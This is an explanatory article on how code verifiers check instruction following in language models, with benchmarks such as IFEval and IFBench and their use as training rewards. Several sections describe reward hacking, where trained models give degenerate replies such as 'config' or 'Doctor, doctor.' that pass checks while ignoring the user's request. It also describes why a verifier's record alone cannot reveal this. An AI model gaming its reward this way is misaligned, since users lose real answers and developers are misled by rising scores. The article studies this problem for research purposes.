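# What Programmatic Instruction Checks Miss: Meaning and Consistency with the Whole Prompt

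## How a program checks whether a model followed an instruction

Instruction following is the ability of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do what a user asks in the way the user asks for it. Developers both test and train models for this ability, and both tasks require them to judge whether each of many thousands of responses complied. One common method is to write a short computer program for each kind of instruction, which checks the response without a person or another model taking part. This works for instructions about the form of the text, such as how long it may be or which words it must include, but users usually want much more than that.

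*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into a *request*, the task the user wants done, and *constraints*, the conditions the response has to meet. Other papers call these conditions instructions. *Directive* is a less confusing word, because in ordinary speech the whole prompt is also an instruction.

A parent might type this into a chatbot: "My eight-week-old has a fever. What should I do? Answer in under 80 words and in a calm tone, use the word 'doctor' at least twice, and mention urgent care first if the baby is under three months." The parent is asking for advice about the fever and adds four instructions, which cover length, tone, a keyword, and what to mention first under a certain condition.

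A program that checks one directive is a *verifier*. For the length directive it needs three steps:

1. Cut the response into words, ignoring punctuation.
2. Count the words.
3. Return 1 if the count is below 80, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier for the keyword is just as short:

1. Turn the whole response into lower case, so that "Doctor" and "doctor" look the same.
2. Count how often "doctor" occurs.
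3. Return 1 if the count is 2 or more, and 0 otherwise.

In symbols, *v*(*c*, *y*) equals 1 if the response *y* meets the directive *c*, and 0 otherwise. Both programs make *syntactic* checks, which depend on counts, patterns and positions but not on what the text means.

No short program covers the rest of the parent's prompt. Nobody knows how to compute calmness by counting. The urgent-care directive looks more promising, because a program can find the phrase "urgent care" and see how early it comes, but the verdict also depends on eight weeks being less than three months, and on the sentence telling the parent to go rather than not to bother. Then there is the request itself, and whether the advice is any good. All of this calls for a *semantic* check, one that requires understanding the text, and so for a person or another language model. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward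 Modeling*, call directives about surface form *hard* and directives about matters such as style *soft*. (Hard here means firm, not difficult.)

### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from such verifiers. It has 25 directive templates. Some have blanks to fill in, such as a number of words, a list of forbidden words or a closing phrase. Others call for an answer without commas, an answer entirely in lower case, or two different answers separated by six asterisks. The parent's length and keyword directives would both fit IFEval templates.

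Adding random directives to a request such as "write an essay" creates two problems. The directives may conflict, as when one calls for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt words a directive identically, a good score may only show that the model can handle that wording. After appending one to three random directives to each base prompt, Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to remove illogical combinations and then to rephrase the remaining prompts. They reviewed the results by hand and ended up with 541 prompts.

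Even a simple verifier makes mistakes. Suppose the directive is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. In raw text the bold type shows up as extra asterisks, the strings no longer match, and the verifier returns 0 for a response that any reader would accept. IFEval deals with this by scoring twice. The *strict* score runs the verifier on the response as it stands. The *loose* score also runs it on altered copies, with bold and italic markers stripped out, with the first line gone (to skip openers like "Sure, here it is:"), with the last line gone, and with every combination of these changes. Counting the untouched original, that makes eight versions, and the directive passes if any version passes:

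$$v_{\text{loose}}(c, y) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} v(c, T_t(y))$$

where *T*ₜ(*y*) is the *t*-th version of the response.

The loose score can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing a line can make a response that broke a word limit pass. The formula also applies to each directive separately, so a reply can pass both directives even though no single version of it meets both. Suppose a model answers the parent with the opening line "Sure, here is what a doctor would say:" and then one paragraph of 78 words that uses "doctor" once. The full text passes the keyword check because it contains "doctor" twice, but it has 86 words and fails the length check. Without the first line, the reply passes the length check but fails the keyword check.

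IFEval also reports each score at two levels. *Instruction-level accuracy* is the share of all directives that the model met. *Prompt-level accuracy* is the share of prompts on which it met every directive that has a verifier. If a model keeps to the parent's word limit but uses "doctor" only once, and then meets the only directive in another prompt, it has met two of three directives (67%) but completed one of two prompts (50%). In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.57% at the instruction level and 76.89% at the prompt level under strict scoring, and 85.37% and 79.30% under loose scoring. Even at the prompt level, the parent's prompt would count as a full success once two verifiers returned 1, whether or not the response satisfied the parts that have no verifier.

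The verifiers also reflect small choices that users never see, some of which appear in Google Research's tests for the IFEval code. A text of exactly 16 words fails the instruction "less than 16 words". A ban on the word "gene" still allows "Generative", because the check for forbidden words looks only for whole words. The word counter also counts strings like "l4ngu4g3" and "d4t4" as words.

### Why developers prefer code to graders

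People could grade the responses instead of a program. Zhou and colleagues object that human graders are slow and expensive, and that a different set of people may reach different verdicts. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades responses, is cheaper, but its grades may be biased and are limited by the judge's ability. Both kinds of grader also lack a clear standard for instructions such as "write with a funny tone".

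*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark with both format directives and directives about meaning, found that replacing one LLM judge with another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so judges can still be used to compare models, but a model's score depends partly on which judge graded it. The paper recommends checking format directives with programs, which return the same verdict every time.

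The time and computing needed to score a response matter even more in training than in testing. Yoon and colleagues trained most of their models on four passes through 95,373 prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt on each pass. That comes to about three million responses to score per model. A word counter can do this with very little computation. People could not score that many, and an LLM judge would have to process each response in full.

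A verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, but a model may produce different text each time from the same prompt, so its score can vary between runs. Liquid AI, a model developer that runs these tests on its own dashboard, samples every prompt five times and averages the results.

### IFBench

By 2025, IFEval no longer separated strong models from weak ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), noted that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. *ComplexIF* reports that the best models of 2026 score close to perfect. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models may have learned IFEval's 25 templates rather than become good at following directives in general. Developers had been generating training data to improve this skill, and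 for at least one model, Nemotron-4 340B, they had taken the directives from IFEval's own list.

IFBench therefore tests models on 58 directives that they had not been trained on. These are often strange, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, or including at least ten palindromes. Some came from language model users who described what they had tried. The team wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting, formatting and copying, and kept only directives for which they could easily write a verifier in Python. They attached most of these to previously unreleased prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Human annotators then confirmed that each directive suited its prompt, so that a request for a summary, for example, did not come with a rule about code. The benchmark has 300 prompts and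 uses strict and loose scoring, much as IFEval does. Ai2 usually quotes prompt-level loose accuracy.

Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The code repository for Ai2's *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 91.3 on IFEval and 42.3 on IFBench, and OpenAI's o3 at 95.0 and 69.3. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the old templates. The gap alone does not prove this, because they also chose the new directives for their difficulty, and some, such as a quota of palindromes, would be hard even for a model that had not overfitted. A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's directives but with different numbers, for instance a limit of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the same range as the test. Only the numbers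 differed, so at least part of what models learn is tied to the particular cases they have practised.

IFBench has remained useful longer than most benchmarks. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) reported a top score of 82.9%, and the testing company Artificial Analysis was using the benchmark in its ranking of current models.

Along with the test, Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain, a set of 29 other directives with verifiers. These are only for training and do not overlap with the 58 in the test.

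Peng and colleagues also released a benchmark called IFBench in 2025. Theirs has 444 pairs of responses and tests whether a *reward model* (a model that scores responses, often for use in training) prefers the response that meets every directive. Below, IFBench means the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues.

### From test to training reward

A program that can score a test can also supply the scores for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program scores each of them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the high scorers become likelier and the low scorers less likely. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. GRPO measures each response against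 the others in its group. If response *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five answers to a maths problem, of which three are right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean is 0.6, so the right answers come out at about +0.8 and the wrong ones at about −1.2, and training pushes the model towards the former kind. If all five had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt. Standard versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving far from its *reference policy*, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

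Pyatkin and colleagues applied this to directives and called the result IF-RLVR. For a prompt with *n* directives, the reward is a weighted sum of the verifiers' results:

$$R(c, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, v_i(c_i, y)$$

Their own formula splits each weight *w*ᵢ into a "multiplier" and a "weight", which is mathematically equivalent. Yoon and colleagues set every weight to 1/*n*, so the reward is the fraction of directives that the response met.

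With equal weights, a reply to the parent earns 1 if it is short enough and contains "doctor" twice, 0.5 if it meets only one of these directives, and 0 if it meets neither. If five replies earn 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is again 0.6, and the advantages are roughly +1.1 for the two best replies, −0.3 for the middle two and −1.6 for the last. Replies that met only one directive become less likely because others in the group met both. The formula does not include the request, the calm tone or the urgent care.

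To make training prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from a public dataset and appended up to six directives to each, drawn from IFEval and IFTrain, using a lookup table to avoid combining contradictory ones. Training with several directives per prompt worked better than training with one, even for IFBench, whose prompts contain at most two. Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained on human-style preferences, rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFBench gain matters more because none of its 58 test directives were in the training set. However, an LLM judge rated the model's answers to the underlying requests lower after training than before.

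## Why a check on one directive says nothing about the rest of the prompt

Training on verifiers can make a model's answers worse even if every verifier works correctly. A word counter can accurately count the words in a reply to a parent's question about a fever and still reward a reply that gives no advice about the fever. The counter checks only one directive, and it measures form, not meaning. Fixing one of these limits would not fix the other.

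### Scope and depth

The *scope* of a check is the part of the prompt that it covers. Its *depth* is whether it is syntactic or semantic. All four combinations exist:

| | Looks only at form | Interprets meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers one directive** | A word counter | An LLM judge that grades only the tone |
| **Covers many requirements** | Code that checks every format rule in the prompt | A careful reader with the whole prompt |

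The tone judge can assess meaning, but it checks only tone, so it would give full marks to a calm paragraph about gardening whatever topic the prompt asked for. The format code covers more of the prompt but doesn't assess meaning, so it can confirm a dozen rules about length, headings and keywords in a text that makes no sense.

Developers often make LLM judges narrow on purpose. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) has a judge work through a checklist one constraint at a time and ignore the other requirements, so each verdict is precise. In *VerIF* (2025), a language model lists the checks a prompt needs but is told to leave out any for the task itself or the quality of the answer. A separate step then sorts the checks into those that simple rules about words can settle and those that need semantic understanding. *VerIF* therefore decides what to check separately from how to check it. *The Consistency Dilemma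 in LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-5-Pro to check only an answer's format and structure, though the model is able to judge whether the answer is right.

Code can also check a response against an entire prompt if the prompt is only about form, but most prompts are not. For example, a few lines of Python can determine whether a response to "List the numbers from 20 down to 1, one per line" is right.

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) gives an example that involves both limits. The prompt asks for a one-sentence restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times, and the response consists of that word six times. A keyword counter passes it. A deeper check on the same directive, which requires each "delicious" to belong to a meaningful sentence, would reject it but would accept a recipe for a delicious cake, because it does not cover the request for a restaurant review.

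### Verifiers that get their own directive wrong

A different fault occurs when a verifier returns the wrong verdict on the one directive it checks. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that asked for the character "#" at least four times. The function for counting characters accepted only the letters a to z, so it could not check the directive. The paper fixed this by letting the function accept any character. Another prompt asked the model to repeat a sentence that contained commas and also to avoid commas, but no response could do both.

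These errors usually lower the model's score. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, includes a manual audit of 100 verdicts. The human verdict matched the program's in 92 cases, and in the other eight the program failed a response that the human passed. One of these responses had enough connectives, but the program's word list omitted some valid forms. None of the program's 53 passes was wrong, though 53 cases are too few to rule out an error rate of about 5%.

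Answer checkers in mathematics show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers on the MATH-500 benchmark and wrongly accepted none. There are exceptions, such as a checker in the survey that accepts any answer off by one when the correct answer is at least 10,000.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the term *instruction–verifier mismatch* for coding tests that check unstated requirements or reject valid solutions. It cites an OpenAI review of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. LLM judges make such mistakes too. When *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* compared some of GPT-5-Pro's format verdicts with a manual review, GPT-5-Pro was too strict in every case where the two disagreed.

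Better code or a better judge prompt can correct faults of this kind, but neither widens the scope of the check. *CAPITU* concludes from its audit that reported scores are lower bounds on true performance, which is reasonable if "performance" means following the listed directives. The conclusion does not follow for performance on the whole prompt, because a response can pass every check and ignore the rest of the prompt.

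### The request is not an input

The scope limit is visible in the notation. A verifier *v*(*c*, *y*) takes a directive *c* and a response *y*. The request *x* does not appear. If some text *y*\* passes all the verifiers for a set of directives, it earns the same reward whatever the user wanted:

$$R(c, y^*) = 1 \quad \text{for every request } x$$

The parent's two checkable directives are to stay under 80 words and to use "doctor" at least twice. The text "Doctor, doctor." meets both, so it gets the full reward as advice about a baby's fever. It would also get the full reward if the same directives came with a request to explain how to become a surgeon or to write a poem about the sea. In principle, a model could learn one such text for each combination of directives and never use the request.

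One sample prompt in Zhou and colleagues' IFEval paper is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must include the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. Only the word limit has a verifier, so a response that got all three details wrong or left them out would have scored the same.

IFEval does have a directive whose check uses the request. The directive tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering, and the verifier compares the opening of the response with the request. The verifier checks only the copy, so a response can pass even if the answer that follows is unrelated to the request.

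Collecting more verdicts from the same verifiers does not help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two hypothetical training runs that use the same starting model, verifier, prompts and random numbers. Every response that passes is correct in one run, while some passing responses are wrong in the other. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the model receives the same updates and writes the same responses. The two training records are therefore identical, and an alarm that uses only the record must go off in both runs or in neither.

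The proof assumes that nothing else is known about which responses are correct. Someone who reads "Doctor, doctor." in the training logs will see the problem at once, but only by using knowledge that the verifier did not supply. Moya and colleagues therefore propose *audits*, in which some passing responses get a separate label for correctness.

### Prompt-level accuracy and prompt-level consistency

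Prompt-level accuracy sounds as though it covers the whole prompt, but it counts only the directives with verifiers. For *N* prompts, where prompt *j* has *n*ⱼ such directives,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n_j} v_{i}(c_{ij}, y_j)$$

For the parent's prompt, which makes one request and gives four directives, the product has only two factors.

A response has *prompt-level consistency* when it agrees with everything the prompt asks. This includes the request and all the directives, with their conditions, the parts of the response they apply to, and their order of priority.

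If the verifiers make no mistakes, every response consistent with its whole prompt passes them, so accuracy sets an upper limit on the rate of consistency but no lower limit. A model with a prompt-level accuracy of 80% might give consistent responses to 80% of the prompts or to none of them. If a verifier wrongly fails good responses, even the upper limit may not hold, because accuracy can fall below the true rate of consistency.

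### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what a reward made only of verifiers omits. Let *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) be the probability of a response in an ideal model that follows both the request and the directives. Bayes' rule splits it into

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on the response, so it does not affect the choice between responses. Of the two remaining terms, log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) is high when the response meets the directives, and log *p*(*y* | *x*) is high when the response is a likely reply to the request alone. The verifier reward is a proxy for only the first of these terms.

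Compare "Doctor, doctor." with a calm, useful 78-word reply that mentions a doctor only once. The two-word text does better on the first term, and the verifiers give it 1 against 0.5. On the second term the useful reply should do far better, at least per word, since hardly anyone answers a question about a fever by saying "doctor" twice. (The comparison has to be per word because the total probability of a text usually shrinks as it gets longer. Yoon and colleagues average over *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes.)

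The reward is an incomplete proxy even for the first term, because that term includes the request and the verifier doesn't take it as input. This omission doesn't affect a word-limit check, but it matters for the urgent-care directive because the baby's age is in the request.

The second term doesn't measure quality either, since a fluent falsehood or a string of platitudes can be a likely reply. Still, the decomposition identifies the missing part well enough that Yoon and colleagues built a training method, CALIF, around an estimate of it.

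### What the best-scoring model looks like

Leaving something out of a reward does not by itself make a model worse at it. Working out which model would score best helps show when the omission does make it worse.

GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy does resemble the missing term. It measures the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

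$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes response *y*, π_ref(*y*) is the same probability under the reference policy, *r*(*y*) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the penalty, responses that the reference policy finds likely cost less. But Yoon and colleagues trained with β = 0.001, so in this objective one point of reward outweighs a difference of up to 1,000 in log-probability. The reference probabilities are also for the whole prompt, directives included, and a reference policy may already tend towards empty replies when a directive is awkward.

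The best possible π has a simple form. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which requires *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) to be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a well-known result, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also derives. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as an update of beliefs: the reference policy is the prior, and the reward is the evidence. If the evidence is only about word counts, the update can change the quality of the answers only to the extent that quality and word count are related.

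*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes rewards that are either 1 or 0. The weight of every passing response is multiplied by the same factor, *e*^(1/β), and that of every failing response by 1, so any two passing responses keep their relative odds. If a useful reply was a third as likely as an empty one before training, and both pass, it is still a third as likely afterwards.

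An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the parent's only directive is that no word may appear more than twice. Good answers usually break this rule, because 70 words of advice tend to repeat "the" or "your". An uninformative reply such as "Fevers vary." follows it. Let the reference policy give good answers 80% of the time, with the probabilities below, and let *e*^(1/β) = 16.

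| Response | Before training | Times 16 if it passes | After dividing by *Z* = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good, passes | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Good, fails | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Empty, passes | 0.15 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| Empty, fails | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The passing rate rises from 0.20 to 0.80, which would look like a large improvement on a benchmark, but the share of good answers falls from 0.80 to about 0.39. As β approaches zero, the failing responses disappear and the share of good answers falls towards 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, the share among the responses that originally passed. Dymetman calls this limit the *filtered model*, which is the original model with its failing responses removed.

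Whether the user has lost anything depends on how much the directive matters. The share of responses that are both good and pass the check has risen from 5% to 20%. If another program reads the output and crashes on the wrong format, a good answer in that format was useless, and training has made usable answers four times as common. But a parent who would have accepted good advice with three uses of "your" now gets it much less often. Moya and colleagues reserve *reward hacking* for cases in which fully correct responses become rarer while the reward rises. The ideal model above does not meet that definition, because every passing response becomes more likely by the same factor.

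The KL penalty does not prevent the loss of good answers because, as Moya and colleagues point out, it limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. In the example, it even works against the user. Suppose a second model also passes 80% of the time, and so earns the same average reward, but has kept its 80% of good answers, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 in the order of the table. This model had to make good passing answers almost 13 times as common, which takes it further from the reference policy. After the penalty, it scores 0.30, while the first, worse model scores 0.50.

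### How real training differs

Real training does not reach this optimum. Even with β = 0.05, fifty times the value Yoon and colleagues usually use, the formula predicts that nearly every response should pass. Yet when they trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B at that setting, its IFBench score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. The comparison is rough, because IFBench uses directives that were not in the training data, but the gap is very large. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so its optimum differs slightly from the one above. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for GRPO and shows that the passing rate settles above the reference policy's.

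The odds among passing responses can also shift. Some developers train without the KL penalty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the training signal then depends only on whether a response passes, not on how the model divides its probability among those that do. In a simple model of training without a penalty, Moya and colleagues find that whichever kind of passing response is more common becomes even more common relative to the other. With the probabilities above, empty passing replies start out three times as common as good ones, so that ratio would grow and the share of good answers could drop below 25%. Moya and colleagues stress that real neural networks need not behave this way.

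Keeping the penalty may not preserve the odds either. Dymetman trained a tiny model on sequences of three symbols, with a reward of 1 when the first symbol matched the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences passed. The model could not represent a direct link between the first and third symbols, so it could not reach the ideal optimum. With β = 0.1, it produced a single passing sequence 97% of the time, because repeating one symbol was an easy way to pass. Language models are much more flexible, but Dymetman argues that it may also be easier for them to concentrate on a few passing outputs than to keep the original variety. Those few outputs need not be useful, because a verifier reward depends only on whether an output passes.

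### Which directives should do the most harm

In the invented example, empty replies pass the directive's check easily and good answers rarely do. Suppose instead that both pass equally often, with the same 80% share of good answers and the same 20% passing rate. The probabilities are then 0.16 for a good answer that passes, 0.64 for a good answer that fails, 0.04 for an empty reply that passes and 0.16 for an empty reply that fails. Training again raises the passing rate to 0.80, but the share of good answers stays at exactly 0.80.

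A short formula covers all such cases. In the ideal model, training changes how often responses pass but not the share of good answers among those that pass (*g*₁) or among those that fail (*g*₀). If the passing rate goes from *A* to μ, then

$$\text{change in share of good answers} = (\mu - A)(g_1 - g_0)$$

In the first example this is 0.60 × (0.25 − 0.9375), or about −0.41. The loss is large when training raises the passing rate a lot and when passing responses are much worse than failing ones. The sign can also flip, as in the last row of this table, where all three cases start with 80% good answers and a passing rate of 20%:

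| Easier to pass for | Good answers that pass at first | Empty replies that pass at first | Good answers after training | Limit as β shrinks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empty replies | 6% | 75% | 39% | 25% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Good answers | 24% | 5% | 91% | 95% |

So the harm should be greatest for directives where empty replies have the largest advantage over good answers in passing the check. Many bans and upper limits are like this. A reply with almost no words cannot exceed a word limit and is unlikely to contain a forbidden word or a comma. Yoon and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for an explanation of a piece of code and forbids repeating any word more than five times. The trained model answered "config", which passes the check on repetition.

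A directive such as "write at least 400 words" should do less harm and might even help, since a full answer is more likely than an empty one to reach that length. But 400 words of filler also pass, so once the model learns to pad and filler becomes common among the passing responses, a minimum length no longer favours good answers. Yoon and colleagues report their training results by type of directive, and these results offer a first test of the prediction.

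## Instructions whose fulfilment depends on meaning

A program can check word limits and keywords exactly, but not an instruction like "answer in a calm tone". For that, a developer can have the program count a *proxy*, something that usually goes with calmness. A response can then pass the check without following the instruction, or follow the instruction and fail the check. Both kinds of response are easy to write when the instruction is about meaning. Making the check stricter or more lenient usually reduces one error and increases the other.

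### A verifier for calmness

A plausible program for the parent's tone directive might reject a reply for any of three reasons:

1. It contains an exclamation mark.
2. It contains a word of two or more letters written entirely in capitals.
3. It contains a word from a list such as "panic", "emergency", "danger" and "deadly".

This reply passes:

Your baby needs urgent care, if there is still time. A fever this early can kill a baby within hours, and every minute you spend reading puts yours at greater risk. Any doctor would have left already. You could ask the doctor why you waited.

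It also has fewer than 80 words, uses "doctor" twice and mentions urgent care first, but it would terrify most parents. The next reply is calm, and it fails:

> Your baby needs to go to urgent care or the emergency department now. At eight weeks, any fever needs a prompt check. Doctors do this every day, so there is no need to panic. You can keep feeding as usual, and the doctor will need to know when the fever began.

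The program rejects the text because it contains "emergency" and "panic", even though "emergency" is part of a hospital department's name and "panic" follows "no need to". The obvious fixes also let through worse text. If the program allows "panic" after "no need to", it also accepts "There is no need to panic until the seizures start." If "emergency" is removed from the list of banned words, the program accepts "This is an emergency and you are already late."

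A more refined program could give every word a score, from soothing to alarming, and add the scores up. But consider these two replies:

- "Do see a doctor. Do not worry."
- "Do worry. Do not see a doctor."

A program that only counts or scores words must give the same result for two sentences that contain the same words, even if their meanings differ. A program that looks at word order can tell them apart, but needs rules for "nothing to worry about", "worry is normal at first" and every other way of using "worry". These rules would still miss "Ask the doctor why you waited", which is frightening but contains no alarming word.

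A trained classifier can do better than a word list. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained one to score soft directives, such as those about style, without human labels. They added directives to each prompt one at a time and assumed that a response followed a directive only if the prompt included it. This method would mislabel a reply that was calm without being asked to be, but Ren and colleagues report that their data agreed closely with human annotators. The classifier is itself a trained language model, so the check is semantic and can make the mistakes that models make.

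### Other directives that code cannot settle

The table lists five kinds of directive, other than tone, that depend on meaning. For each, it gives a reasonable proxy, a response that passes the proxy but violates the directive, and a response that follows the directive but fails the proxy.

| Directive | Coded proxy | Passes but breaks the directive | Fails but follows the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
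| **Audience:** explain vaccines to a ten-year-old | Flesch–Kincaid grade of 5 or lower | "B cells bind the shot's key part. T cells prime them. Then they class switch." | "Imagine your body has tiny police officers, and a vaccination shows them a photograph of the burglar before the burglar ever arrives." |
| **Required argument:** defend school uniforms and answer the objection about cost | Contains "cost" and "however" | "Some people object to the cost. However, uniforms look smart." | "A blazer is a lot of money for some families, so schools should lend them out free." |
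| **Avoided topic:** write a birthday toast for my sister and don't bring up her divorce | Does not contain "divorce", "ex-husband" or "separated" | "You have been so much happier since Mark moved out." | "Nobody has ever separated eggs with such confidence." |
| **Accuracy:** say when the first artificial ice rink opened, and get the year right | Contains "1876" | "Nobody managed it until long after 1876." | "Eighteen seventy-six." |
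| **Degree:** explain how to change a flat tyre, and be brief but complete | At most 50 words, including "jack", "nuts" and "spare" | "Loosen the nuts, jack up the car and put on the spare." | A 65-word answer that also covers the handbrake and tightening the nuts again |

The audience proxy is a widely used readability formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

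The passage about B cells has 15 words in three sentences, and every word has one syllable, so its grade is −1.8. The sentence about the burglar has 22 words and 39 syllables, so its grade is 13.9, the level of a university student. The formula ranks them in the wrong order because it measures the length of words and sentences, not whether a child has met the ideas before.

A keyword can show that a subject came up, but not that the response made an argument about it. In the uniform example, "However, uniforms look smart" does not answer the objection about cost. A program would have to recognise whether one sentence answers another, which depends on what both mean.

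Forbidden topics are hard to check for the opposite reason; the program has to show that something is absent. People can refer to a divorce without using any particular word, so the list of forbidden words has to keep growing. Each addition also blocks harmless uses, such as "separated" in "separated eggs."

Accuracy is the easiest of the five to approximate, at least when the answer is short and already known. Answer checkers in mathematics work this way. But most requests have no single correct string. A program that checked the facts in a reply about fever would need to recognise every true and false statement a model might make about fevers.

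Directives of degree are also hard to check because the right threshold depends on the request. Fifty words are enough to explain how to boil an egg but far too few to explain how to file a tax return. A verifier *v*(*c*, *y*) does not take the request as input, so a fixed limit will be wrong for many prompts. A language model could choose a limit for each prompt, but the program would then enforce the model's guess about how long a complete answer should be.

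### Code and judges on the same test

*VerIF* measured how well code and LLM judges check hard directives, which are about length, format and keywords, and soft directives, which are about style and content. For each response pair from Peng and colleagues' benchmark, the checker had to pick the response that follows the instruction better. The code-only checker ran an automatically generated program for each directive. Of the two LLM judges, QwQ-32B reasons at length before it answers and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct does not.

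| Checker | Worse response breaks only hard directives | Worse response breaks only soft directives | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct alone | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard directives, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the checker's accuracy of 13.2% looks worse than chance. This is probably because ties count as misses. If two responses differ only in style, programs that check length and keywords will usually give both the same score.

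The judges do badly on hard directives for a different reason. QwQ-32B was especially weak on length and keywords, and *VerIF* suggests that this is because language models are poor at counting. A 78-word reply and an 86-word one read much the same unless you count the words. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* that GPT-4.1 tends to estimate the number of words in a response.

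Combining the two methods gives the best result over all pairs, almost ten points above code alone, because each method handles the directives that suit it. Within each kind of directive, the combination adds almost nothing to the better method. On soft directives it scores the same as QwQ-32B alone, so it fails to pick the better response in more than half of these pairs.

These results are from 2025, and judges have since improved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on PreciseIF, the part of the RewardBench v2 benchmark that covers following precise instructions. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 34.4 alone and 46.6 with code added. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 61.8 alone and 66.4 with code. Adding code helped the newer judge less, but PreciseIF does not report hard and soft directives separately, so the newer judge's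 higher score could come from better counting, a better grasp of meaning, or both.

Code catches failures that even newer model judges miss. Weng and colleagues scored 16 responses to each of 100 prompts with code-checkable directives. When only models scored the responses, the top-ranked response met every checkable directive in 48.0% of cases. Adding code to the scoring raised this to 69.5%, but some increase was expected because the same programs were also used to measure success. The 48.0% is more informative about what the models miss, although for some prompts, none of the 16 responses may have met every directive.

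Su and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 has a strong bias towards leniency when judging whether responses follow their instructions. They tested it on a benchmark they built of 820 responses, of which 391 follow their instructions and 429 do not. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected only 2 of the good responses but accepted 347 of the bad ones, or 81%. Some of the bad responses had the right tone and topic and missed only a detail such as the word count.

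### How many directives lie outside code

IFEval and IFBench contain only directives that a program can verify, so they cannot show how often directives need a semantic check. Other collections suggest that most do, but the proportion depends heavily on who wrote the directives and what counts as hard.

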